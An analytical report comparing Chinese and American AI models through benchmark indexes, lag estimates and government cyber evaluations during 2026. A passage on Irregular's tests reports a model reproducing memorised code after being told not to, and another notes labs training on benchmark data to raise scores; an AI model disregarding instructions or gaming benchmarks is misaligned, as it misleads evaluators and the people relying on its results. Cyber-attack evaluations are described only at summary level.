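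A single number also hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat every other model in a contest to build attractive web pages and was at the frontier in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. But it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, on FrontierMath. Moonshot's announcement listed 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. However, 24 tested vision or multi-step work with tools, and none tested advanced mathematics. An index reduces the developer's influence over the choice of tests, though it still depends on which benchmarks people have run.

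### From points to months

The capability lag is the time since the American frontier was at China's current level. It is hard to measure exactly because companies release models weeks or months apart, and a Chinese model almost never gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Analysts therefore use one of three reference points, and scaling01 calculated the lag using each of them for Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026.

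| Method | Reference point | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Last frontier model matched | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 5.3 months |
| Next frontier model above | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Distance between trend lines | Lines fitted to each country's best models | 6.1 months |

Counting from the last model that a Chinese model matched tends to overstate the lag, since the Chinese model is usually somewhat better than that one. Counting from the next model above it understates the lag, because the Chinese model is not yet as good. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they avoid both errors and show whether the gap is growing. But trend lines depend on the shape of the fitted curve and can obscure real jumps in capability. If Kimi K3 was a lasting break from the earlier Chinese trend, the 6.1-month estimate is too long.

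The lag also depends on when it is calculated. If it is counted from a past American release, it grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. In Epoch's scores of 1 September, Kimi K3 was still the highest-scoring Chinese model and still scored between the same two OpenAI models, but its lag had grown from 4.4–5.3 months to 5.9–6.8 months.

This number looks backward, so American releases don't immediately change it. If an American company doubled its lead in points tomorrow, Kimi K3 would still match the American frontier from the same number of months ago. The lag can therefore stay steady while the gap in ability widens. A forward-looking lag is the time China will take to reach today's best American model, which requires a forecast. For Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access that came out in April 2026, scaling01's trend line for China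 gave 11 months, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. One index and one week's data can thus produce both "five months behind" and "eleven months behind", depending on which lag is used.

All these figures are less exact than their decimal places suggest. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. The 90 percent confidence interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a range equal to a little over four months. Some of that error cancels out when models are compared, because revisions of the index tend to move neighbouring models together, but a one-month difference between two published lags is well within the error.

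### Four months between open and closed models

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of four months between open-weight and closed models, not between China and the United States. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, it compared the best open-weight model available with the best model of any kind. The average difference was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. Those 8 points correspond to several different lengths of time, so the estimate depends heavily on how points are converted to months.

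| How to convert the gap | Time |
|---|---|
| Epoch's published rule | 4 months |
| Epoch's stricter rule | 6 months |
| 8 points at 14 points a year | About 7 months |
| Time between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are about 8 points apart | 8½ months |

Epoch's published rule is lenient toward open models. To account for uncertainty, its researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated every score. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5. Kimi was probably the weaker model, but its interval is so wide that it could easily pass the 5 percent test, and matching a more recent model shortens the measured lag. The stricter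 rule requires the open model to have the higher central score, which gives a lag of six months.

The open models were thus probably six or seven months behind, though the gap might have been as short as about four months. The 8½ months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is a little too long an estimate, because GPT-5.4 Pro scored within half a point of GPT-5.5 seven weeks before GPT-5.5 was released.

Dividing by 14 also assumes that the frontier keeps moving at its recent speed. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about 6 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would be a lag of 16 months. The lag in months can therefore shrink because the leader has sped up, even if the difference in ability stays the same.

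Epoch says its estimate may be too low because open models perform worse on private benchmarks and because closed laboratories don't always release their best models, which therefore aren't counted in the measured frontier.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so the open–closed gap is usually close to the gap between the two countries. But Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, scored 153.6 in Epoch AI's September data, while Kimi K2.6, the best open Chinese model at that point, scored 151.0. If Alibaba kept the weights private, as it did with Qwen3-Max, an open–closed comparison would have left out the best Chinese model then and made China look about two months further behind than it was.

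### Epoch's series for China and the United States

Epoch AI tracks the gap between the two countries in a separate series. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the time since the best American score was last at or below it, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier over that period came from the United States.

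The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which was then more than a year old. The series ends around December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet overtaken OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. According to the September 2026 scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the first to pass o3 clearly, in January 2026, about nine months after o3's release. Kimi K3's lag of five months in July was shorter than the average, and its lag at the start of September was close to the average.

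A more recent Epoch figure, from the cybersecurity index that Barry describes, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Ahmed cites Epoch for a gap of that size but describes it as a gap in intelligence, probably based on this cybersecurity result. Epoch's general index had no score for GLM-5.3 at the start of September. The figure happens to be close to Epoch's seven-month average for China, but it measures only cybersecurity.

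### One model, five lags

The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of rule. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, and evaluators have since matched it with American models of very different ages. UK AISI's results come from The Decoder's report *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

| Test | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, in Hindustan Times | A model from February 2026 | 4 months |
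| UK AISI, 70 short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, general capability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, September scores | Between GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 7 to 8 months |

UK AISI's two results differ although the model and the subject are the same. One of the simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, so a model that knows enough about security can still fail by losing track of a long plan. The institute treats the result from the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios. But most definitions of AGI require the ability to work through a long plan, so the longer lag may be more informative.

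Håvard Tveit Ihle's estimates from before GLM-5.2, reported in the Hindustan Times, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. That difference is larger than the difference between any two conversion methods for Kimi K3.

The same article says that Claude Fable 5 was about 17 percent "cleverer" than GLM-5.2. That percentage compares GLM-5.2 with the best American model of June 2026, while the four-month figure compares it with an American model it had already matched. A constant 17 percent gap could correspond to a lag of four months or a year, depending on how fast the leader was improving.

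### Percentages of a rating

Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March 2026, the basis for its verdict that the gap had effectively closed. It used ratings from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected share of the votes is:

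P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the item response equation, with a rival model in place of the task and a different unit. For d = 54, the formula gives 0.577, so the higher-rated model should win about 58 percent of the votes. The same 54 points could be almost any percentage of the leader's rating, depending on where the scale's zero is set, which is as arbitrary here as in Epoch's index.

| Leader's rating | Rival's rating | "Percentage gap" | Leader's expected win rate |
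|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1,446 | 3.6% | 58% |
| 2,500 | 2,446 | 2.2% | 58% |
| 100 | 46 | 54% | 58% |

The operators of such a site could add 1,000 to every rating without changing any prediction, and the American lead, expressed as a percentage, would fall by two-fifths. Stanford's 2.7 percent can't be converted to a win rate without knowing the leader's rating. It means a lead of 54 points and a win rate of 58 percent if the leader was rated 2,000, but about 40 points and 56 percent if the leader was rated 1,500.

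Either win rate describes a small lead. A visitor who tried both models on everyday questions might not notice which was better. But votes record what people prefer, and most questions people ask a chatbot are easy for both models. When both answers are good, the vote is close to random, even if one model is much better at a week-long engineering task. The ratings therefore support the claim that Chinese chatbots are nearly as pleasant to use as American ones, but they are weak evidence about the kinds of work that still separate the best systems from AGI.

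### Percentages of a test score

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, published a similar but better-supported figure in October. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports the analysis by Robert Lea, who compared scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, a gap of 2.3 points, or just under 3 percent of Anthropic's score. Lea put the gap at about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year.

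Unlike an Elo rating, a test score has a real zero, so one score can meaningfully be expressed as a percentage of another. But that percentage makes strong models look closer than they are, because neither can score above 100. If the scores are shares of correct answers, DeepSeek's model got 18.9 percent of the test wrong and Anthropic's got 16.6 percent wrong, so DeepSeek's model made about 14 percent more errors. The difference in errors is more useful to someone who has to find and correct the mistakes.

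The item response equation shows how misleading percentages become near the top of a scale. Suppose two models differ in ability by one unit. On a test whose difficulty equals the weaker model's ability, they score 50 and 73 percent, so the weaker one is 32 percent behind. If both improve by three units, they score 95 and 98 percent on the same test, and the weaker one is 3 percent behind. The difference in ability has not changed, and the weaker model now makes more than twice as many errors as the stronger one.

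That effect probably isn't the main reason the gap narrowed on LiveBench. In the units of the equation, 81.1 and 83.4 percent are about 0.16 apart. If the American leader scored 75 percent earlier in the year, a 15 percent deficit would have been about 0.53 units. DeepSeek seems to have really caught up on this benchmark, or nearly so. Lea noted, however, that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and a much wider gap appeared on a different set of tests within the month.

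### What Artificial Analysis measures

Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index and chooses how to weight them. In August, GLM-5.3 looked almost level with the American leaders on the index, scoring 60 against 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On a new version of the index in late October, GLM-5.3 scored 32 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

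Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced or revised most of the tests, so the lower score didn't mean GLM-5.3 had become half as capable. Benchmarks with private questions or answers now made up 60 percent of the index. Part of the larger gap reflects a newer American leader, but the new tests also widened it. In the firm's own comparison, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader was 3 points on the previous version of the index and 12 on the new one.

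DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which was 3 percent behind on LiveBench, did as badly as GLM-5.3. Its October version scored 32 overall, 45 percent below Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 13 percent, against 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra, on research tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. On a private coding benchmark graded on whether the maintainer of a real project would accept the change, it scored 28 percent, against 46 percent for the leader.

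The new tests are harder as well as more private, and difficulty alone can widen a gap in points. For its physics benchmark, Artificial Analysis started with 70 questions and removed the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 45 percent, a gap of 27 points. If both models could also solve the other 30, their scores on all 70 would be 84 and 69 percent, a gap of 15 points. The wider gap is still meaningful, because the easy questions couldn't distinguish the models. But a reader who saw 15 points one month and 27 the next might wrongly think that China had fallen further behind.

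Privacy matters because companies have a strong incentive to score well on prominent rankings. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that scores on this index directly affect some Chinese companies' share prices and help them raise money, and that many laboratories buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. It describes this as standard practice across the industry, including outside China, and says Z.ai probably hasn't deliberately ruined its model to raise its scores.

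Ahmed reported that by late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65 on the index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. A month earlier, the leading American and Chinese scores were 58 and 46. If both pairs come from the same version of the index, the American lead grew from 12 points to 18. Kimi's late-November score was 72 percent of Fable's, but the index is a weighted mixture of success rates and other kinds of score, so this doesn't mean Kimi has 72 percent of Fable's intelligence or of any other ability.

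Spending also affects the scores. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 98 cents a task and scored 35, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro. At its highest setting, it cost about ten dollars a task and scored 58. The published gap is based mostly on models at their most expensive settings, so it is useful for judging the limits of their ability but of little use to a company with a fixed budget.

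Converting the Artificial Analysis index to months still leaves the result dependent on the index's tests. Using the same model, date and method, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the July version of the index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. He regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness because the July version gave 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and work with tools, and did not account for the difficulty of each test. The October version gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, which answers part of that objection.

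### Which figures can be compared

Two figures are comparable if they come from the same version of the same measure, cover the same groups of models, and use the same rule for turning scores into a gap. Few of the headline figures from 2026 meet all three conditions.

| Figure | What it compares | Measure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | China and the US | Epoch's general index | 2023 to about December 2025 |
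| 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3 and the US frontier | Epoch's general index | July 2026 |
| 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule | Open and closed models | Epoch's general index | January to May 2026 |
| 6 to 7 months | Open and closed models | Epoch's cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3, released August 2026 |
| 2.7% | China and the US | Votes by users | March 2026 |
| 3% | China and the US | LiveBench | October 2026 |
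| 12 points | Best open-weight model and the leader | Artificial Analysis, October version | October 2026 |
| 18 points | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | Artificial Analysis | November 2026 |

The top two rows are comparable because both measure the distance between the countries on one index, though a single model on its release day usually looks better than a long-run average. The 12 and 18 points are also comparable if the index didn't change in between, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in Artificial Analysis's October comparison, even though Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Bloomberg's 15, 9 and 3 percent can be read as a series on LiveBench. The agreement between Stanford's 2.7 percent and Bloomberg's 3 percent is a coincidence, because Stanford's figure is a fraction of an arbitrary rating and Bloomberg's is a fraction of a test score.

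Epoch's index is the best of these measures for judging the general lag between the two countries, because it covers many benchmarks, adjusts for their difficulty and goes back to 2023. It put China about five months behind in July 2026 and six to seven months behind at the start of September. The true lag was probably somewhat longer, since the index relies heavily on public tests and Chinese models have repeatedly done worse on private ones. CAISI's estimate of eight months, which is based partly on private questions, is consistent with a longer lag.

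## Independent tests of Chinese models

The eight-month estimate comes from tests that CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published on 1 May. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The estimates differ mostly because CAISI and DeepSeek counted different tests.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek publishes V4's weights, so CAISI could run the model on cloud servers under its own control. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends, with reasoning at the maximum, and checked its installation by reproducing the company's published score on one science test. It then ran nine benchmarks in five fields, which it had committed to in advance so that it couldn't choose tests by their results.

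Two of the nine were held out. One was ARC-AGI-2's "semi-private" set of abstract reasoning puzzles, which comes from the ARC Prize Foundation and which only a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, the model must rewrite a working program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the new version behaves like the original.

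| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | High-school competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | The same | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | The same | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and doctoral-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
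| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Security puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (held out) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% | Not given |

In mathematics, DeepSeek's model was within three points of GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, on every test. But the problems are meant for advanced high-school students, and all four models scored at least 90 percent. Scores that close to the maximum can't show which model would do better on harder problems. On ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, where the scores weren't all near the maximum, DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 and 34 points.

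CAISI combined the results into one score per model, using the same kind of item response model as Epoch. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A gap of 460 points therefore multiplies them by:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of solving it are 14 to 1, or about 93 percent. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true figure is between 92 and 95 percent if the two errors are independent.

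The effect of the same 460-point gap depends on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek solves a task 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61 percent of the time. If DeepSeek solves it 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6 percent of the time, a difference a user would hardly notice.

The jump from 50 to 93 percent applies to single tasks at the edge of DeepSeek's ability. Each benchmark in the table mixes tasks of different difficulty, so none shows that jump, and the gap in overall scores will usually be smaller. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 30 are so easy that both models solve them and 30 so hard that neither does. If DeepSeek solves half of the other 40, it scores 50. GPT-5.5 solves about 37 of them and scores 67.

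CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The American frontier gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months or so between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, the odds of solving a given hard task rise tenfold in a little over seven months, so an eight-month lag in this period was a large difference in what the models could do.

### Two months or eight

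DeepSeek's technical report presented V4 as about equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's own scores support the comparison with Opus 4.6 on the six public tests of mathematics, science and software, where V4 averages 88 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 87. On the other three tests, which were not in DeepSeek's report, V4 averages 41 percent, Opus 4.6 56 and GPT-5.5 76.

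A company can select flattering tests without being dishonest. It tends to publish results on the tests its engineers watched during development, which are the ones on which the model improved most. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, which protects against that kind of selection, though someone still had to choose the tests.

The lag also depends on how CAISI weights the tests. It gives each of the five fields equal weight, divided equally among the field's tests. Applied to the nine tests alone, this rule gives half the weight to the three on which DeepSeek did badly. ARC-AGI-2 counts as much as all three mathematics tests together because it is the only test of abstract reasoning. An analyst who gave its puzzles less weight would get a lag shorter than eight months. CAISI's choice still seems better than a plain average of the nine, which would give a third of the weight to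 school mathematics that every model had nearly mastered.

The same issue makes it harder to compare CAISI's reports with one another. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) rated the model as comparable to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, so China's lag seemed to have shrunk by two months since the spring. But none of the 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall score tests abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. On the tests that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 was only slightly better. It scored 75 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, against DeepSeek's 74, and 42 percent on PortBench, against 44. Its clearest gain was on the security puzzles, where it scored 39 percent, against an estimated 32. Some of the two-month improvement may therefore come from the change of tests.

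### Contamination or ability

Contamination could explain why Chinese models do worse on the held-out tests. If a model's training data included a benchmark's questions or answers, its score partly reflects memory, so the public scores would be too high. Another possible explanation is that the held-out tests happen to demand abilities in which Chinese models are weaker. In that case, the public scores would be accurate, but the public tests would measure the wrong abilities.

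The results of the two software tests look like evidence of contamination. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but by 34 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 also did worse on PortBench. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on that test.

Contamination explains other results less well. The security puzzles in CTF-Archive are public, yet DeepSeek did as badly on them as on the held-out tests. If DeepSeek trailed only because the other tests were secret, the gap on these puzzles should have been small. However, CAISI ran only a subset of the puzzles on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest of the score statistically.

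The comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, is even stronger evidence. It scored within three points of DeepSeek on six of the eight tests that both took, including both software tests and the security puzzles. Its overall score was 749, against DeepSeek's 800, a difference within the margin of error. A model can evidently do well on the familiar tests and poorly on PortBench simply because it is less capable than the leaders, wherever it was built.

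Held-out tests also have quirks. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by six points on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 17 on PortBench. The PortBench result alone doesn't show that Anthropic was far behind OpenAI in software, and a Chinese model's result on that test deserves the same caution. The pattern recurs across tests and companies, however, which makes the evidence stronger. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93 percent on one of the school mathematics tests, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, it scored 40 percent, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5.

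In October 2026, the security research firm Irregular published tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that gave direct evidence of memorisation. In one set, the model had to find weaknesses in open-source software. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The rules allowed this, but the results do not show whether the model had found the weaknesses or remembered them. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had explicitly told it not to.

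Irregular's result shows that a high score can overstate how well a model would handle code outside its training data. American models were also trained on a lot of open-source code, so without the same figure for them, the result doesn't establish that Chinese models rely more on memory. Contamination probably inflates some Chinese scores, but the resemblance to GPT-5.4 mini suggests that most of the gap on the harder tests is a real difference in ability.

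### Objections to CAISI's results

PortBench is private, so outsiders have to trust a government office that its tasks are fair and its scoring has no bugs. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own cloud servers but reached the American models through online services, so an American company could in principle have seen the private questions, while Z.ai could not. Nothing suggests that any company made use of this.

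Evaluators accept these drawbacks because widely distributed tests have a worse one. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models "overfit" to them. Only two of the nine benchmarks have these drawbacks. DeepSeek's weights are public, so any laboratory with enough hardware can repeat the other seven, including the security puzzles on which CAISI found one of the largest gaps. Of the remaining two, ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a foundation outside the government, so PortBench is the only test for which readers have to rely on CAISI alone.

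CAISI's place in the government is a more serious concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" in CAISI's September 2025 announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation. By late November 2026 the government had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official NIST page, which carries the new name, lists duties that include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. An office with that mandate has a reason to want Chinese models to look weak, though officials who want money for a race might prefer them to look strong.

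Its published results don't consistently favor either American or Chinese models. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53 percent. In July, it judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of an American model only four months older. Epoch AI, which is not part of the government, used a different method and found an average lag of seven months. An agency could still distort its results in ways that outsiders would miss, but if the eight-month figure were heavily distorted, it would probably differ more from Epoch's.

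The widening trend in CAISI's May report is easier to dispute than its estimate of the lag. The Decoder pointed out that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the countries growing, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding roughly steady. Such fitted lines depend heavily on a few recent models. Two months after the report, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 six months behind. Even allowing for the change of tests, that result gives little support to the claim that the gap is steadily growing.

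The last major objection concerns the scaffold and the budget. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. CAISI used the same simple one for every model, although companies tune their models to work with particular tools. It also limited how much text each model could process per task, counted in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write:

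weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

The limit was one million weighted tokens for PortBench and the security puzzles, and half that for SWE-Bench Verified. For example, a model might write 400,000 tokens and read 500,000 tokens of new material. Rereading its earlier work at every step brings its total input to 20 million. Its weighted total is then 400,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 915,000, just under the one-million limit. A model that works in many small steps, or thinks at great length, will reach the limit sooner than an equally able model that takes fewer steps or thinks less.

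These choices change scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics until CAISI added a prompt that Z.ai had recommended. The model scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, in CAISI's July assessment and 24 percent two weeks later in a joint British and American assessment. UK AISI has acknowledged that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because the institute made no special effort to maximize their performance.

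Testing all models the same way is therefore only a partial answer, since one setup can suit some models better than others. But the known effects are much smaller than the gaps between the models' scores. If a better scaffold and a larger budget raised DeepSeek's PortBench score by ten points, it would still trail GPT-5.5 by 24 points. The limits CAISI lists apply to the software and security tests, so they probably don't explain the gap on ARC-AGI-2 either.

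### Kimi K3 and the cybersecurity tests

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that the model had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's vote-based ranking of text models, and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint test in which Kimi K3 was well behind.

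*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. The first, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that UK AISI also gave GLM-5.2, and it is scored by how far the model gets. The second, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on known flaws in browser software. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives the exact ExploitBench averages.

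| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs | Not given | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 for the two best |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed at the highest level | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in this field a month earlier, but its gain of six steps was only about half the distance that remained to the American average. The Decoder suggested that distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, may be one reason Kimi does so much worse here than in other fields.

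The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. The model also had only ten runs on the network, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average step reached is therefore more reliable evidence than the single completion.

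The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. The test is therefore weak evidence of how any of these models would do against a well-protected company. The American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, so their scores measure capability, and the versions sold to the public refuse more requests.

UK AISI also estimated the lag for open-weight models in general. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. GLM-5.2 came closer on the simulated network, where it matched Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at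 the frontier in cyber.

The four-to-seven-month estimate covers one field and only models with published weights, so it doesn't measure the general gap between China and the United States. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that open-weight models are relatively strongest at short coding tasks, and that the institute's set of these tasks was becoming too easy to separate the best models. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this, with a lag of four months in cybersecurity and six months overall.

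Tests of GLM-5.3, which was released in August, gave conflicting results. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST, CAISI's parent institute, called the model the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Epoch's cybersecurity index estimated the gap at six to seven months. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on a software flaw in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model.

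Anthropic's result looks like near-parity, but in Irregular's tests GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. Part of the contrast arises because the models used for comparison differ in age. Astra came out in September and the first Mythos model in April. Irregular's two assessments also used different scenarios, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The length of the tasks probably matters too, because Anthropic counted single attacks on single flaws, while Irregular's scenarios required the model to complete several stages that depended on one another.

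Meanwhile, the American models were moving on to harder exercises. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a new simulated network that UK AISI built with no planned route through it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours. The institute listed several limitations, including a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than intended.

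All three models were OpenAI's, so the exercise offers no direct comparison with Chinese models. But it shows how misleading a gap in scores can be. Two of the models were released two months apart, and one scored zero while the other got full marks. A Chinese model that scored zero might therefore be only slightly weaker than Sol or far behind it.

### Unfamiliar problems and long tasks

Chinese models come closest to American ones on familiar types of questions with short answers. They fall further behind when a problem is unlike anything in their training or takes many steps. Most definitions of AGI stress the ability to solve both of these kinds of problems.

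The evidence on unfamiliar problems comes mainly from puzzles and advanced mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, well below Claude Opus 4.6's 63 percent, although the two models had been level on public tests of mathematics, science and software. Kimi K3 trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath's research-level problems. This result is more informative than the ties on high-school competitions, because FrontierMath was still hard enough to show differences between strong models.

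The gap is widest on ARC-AGI-3, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81 percent and GPT-6.2 scored 100. That may reflect only a short lag in time, because American scores on the test's games rose very quickly after July. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading American model released that month, scored 7.8 percent on the Standard harness, not far above the October version of V4.1 Flash. V4.1 Flash was also not China's strongest model on Artificial Analysis's index.

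Long tasks magnify differences in a simpler way, because small differences in reliability add up. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, every step is equally hard, and one failure ends the run. The chance of completing it is then:

P = q³²

Here q is the chance of succeeding at each step. A model that succeeds at 93 percent of steps completes about one run in ten, as Kimi K3 did, while one that succeeds at 99 percent completes about seven in ten, as the best American model did. On a test of single steps, their scores of 93 and 99 percent would look nearly equal.

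Real attacks are less regular than this because some steps are much harder than others, and models tend to get stuck on particular ones. According to thezvi, who quotes UK AISI's results, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of the simulated network and then stalled. A Chinese company might catch up quickly by training for one kind of step if that is the obstacle, but it will probably need broader improvements if the cause is a general loss of reliability over long tasks.

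A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human. A human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed it one time in ten, and even the top of the plausible range for its true success rate is below half, so its 50 percent time horizon on this kind of work was probably shorter than 20 hours. The two best American models completed it six and seven times in ten, so their time horizons were probably longer than that. These figures describe one network and one kind of work, and they could be quite different for writing a legal brief or running an experiment.

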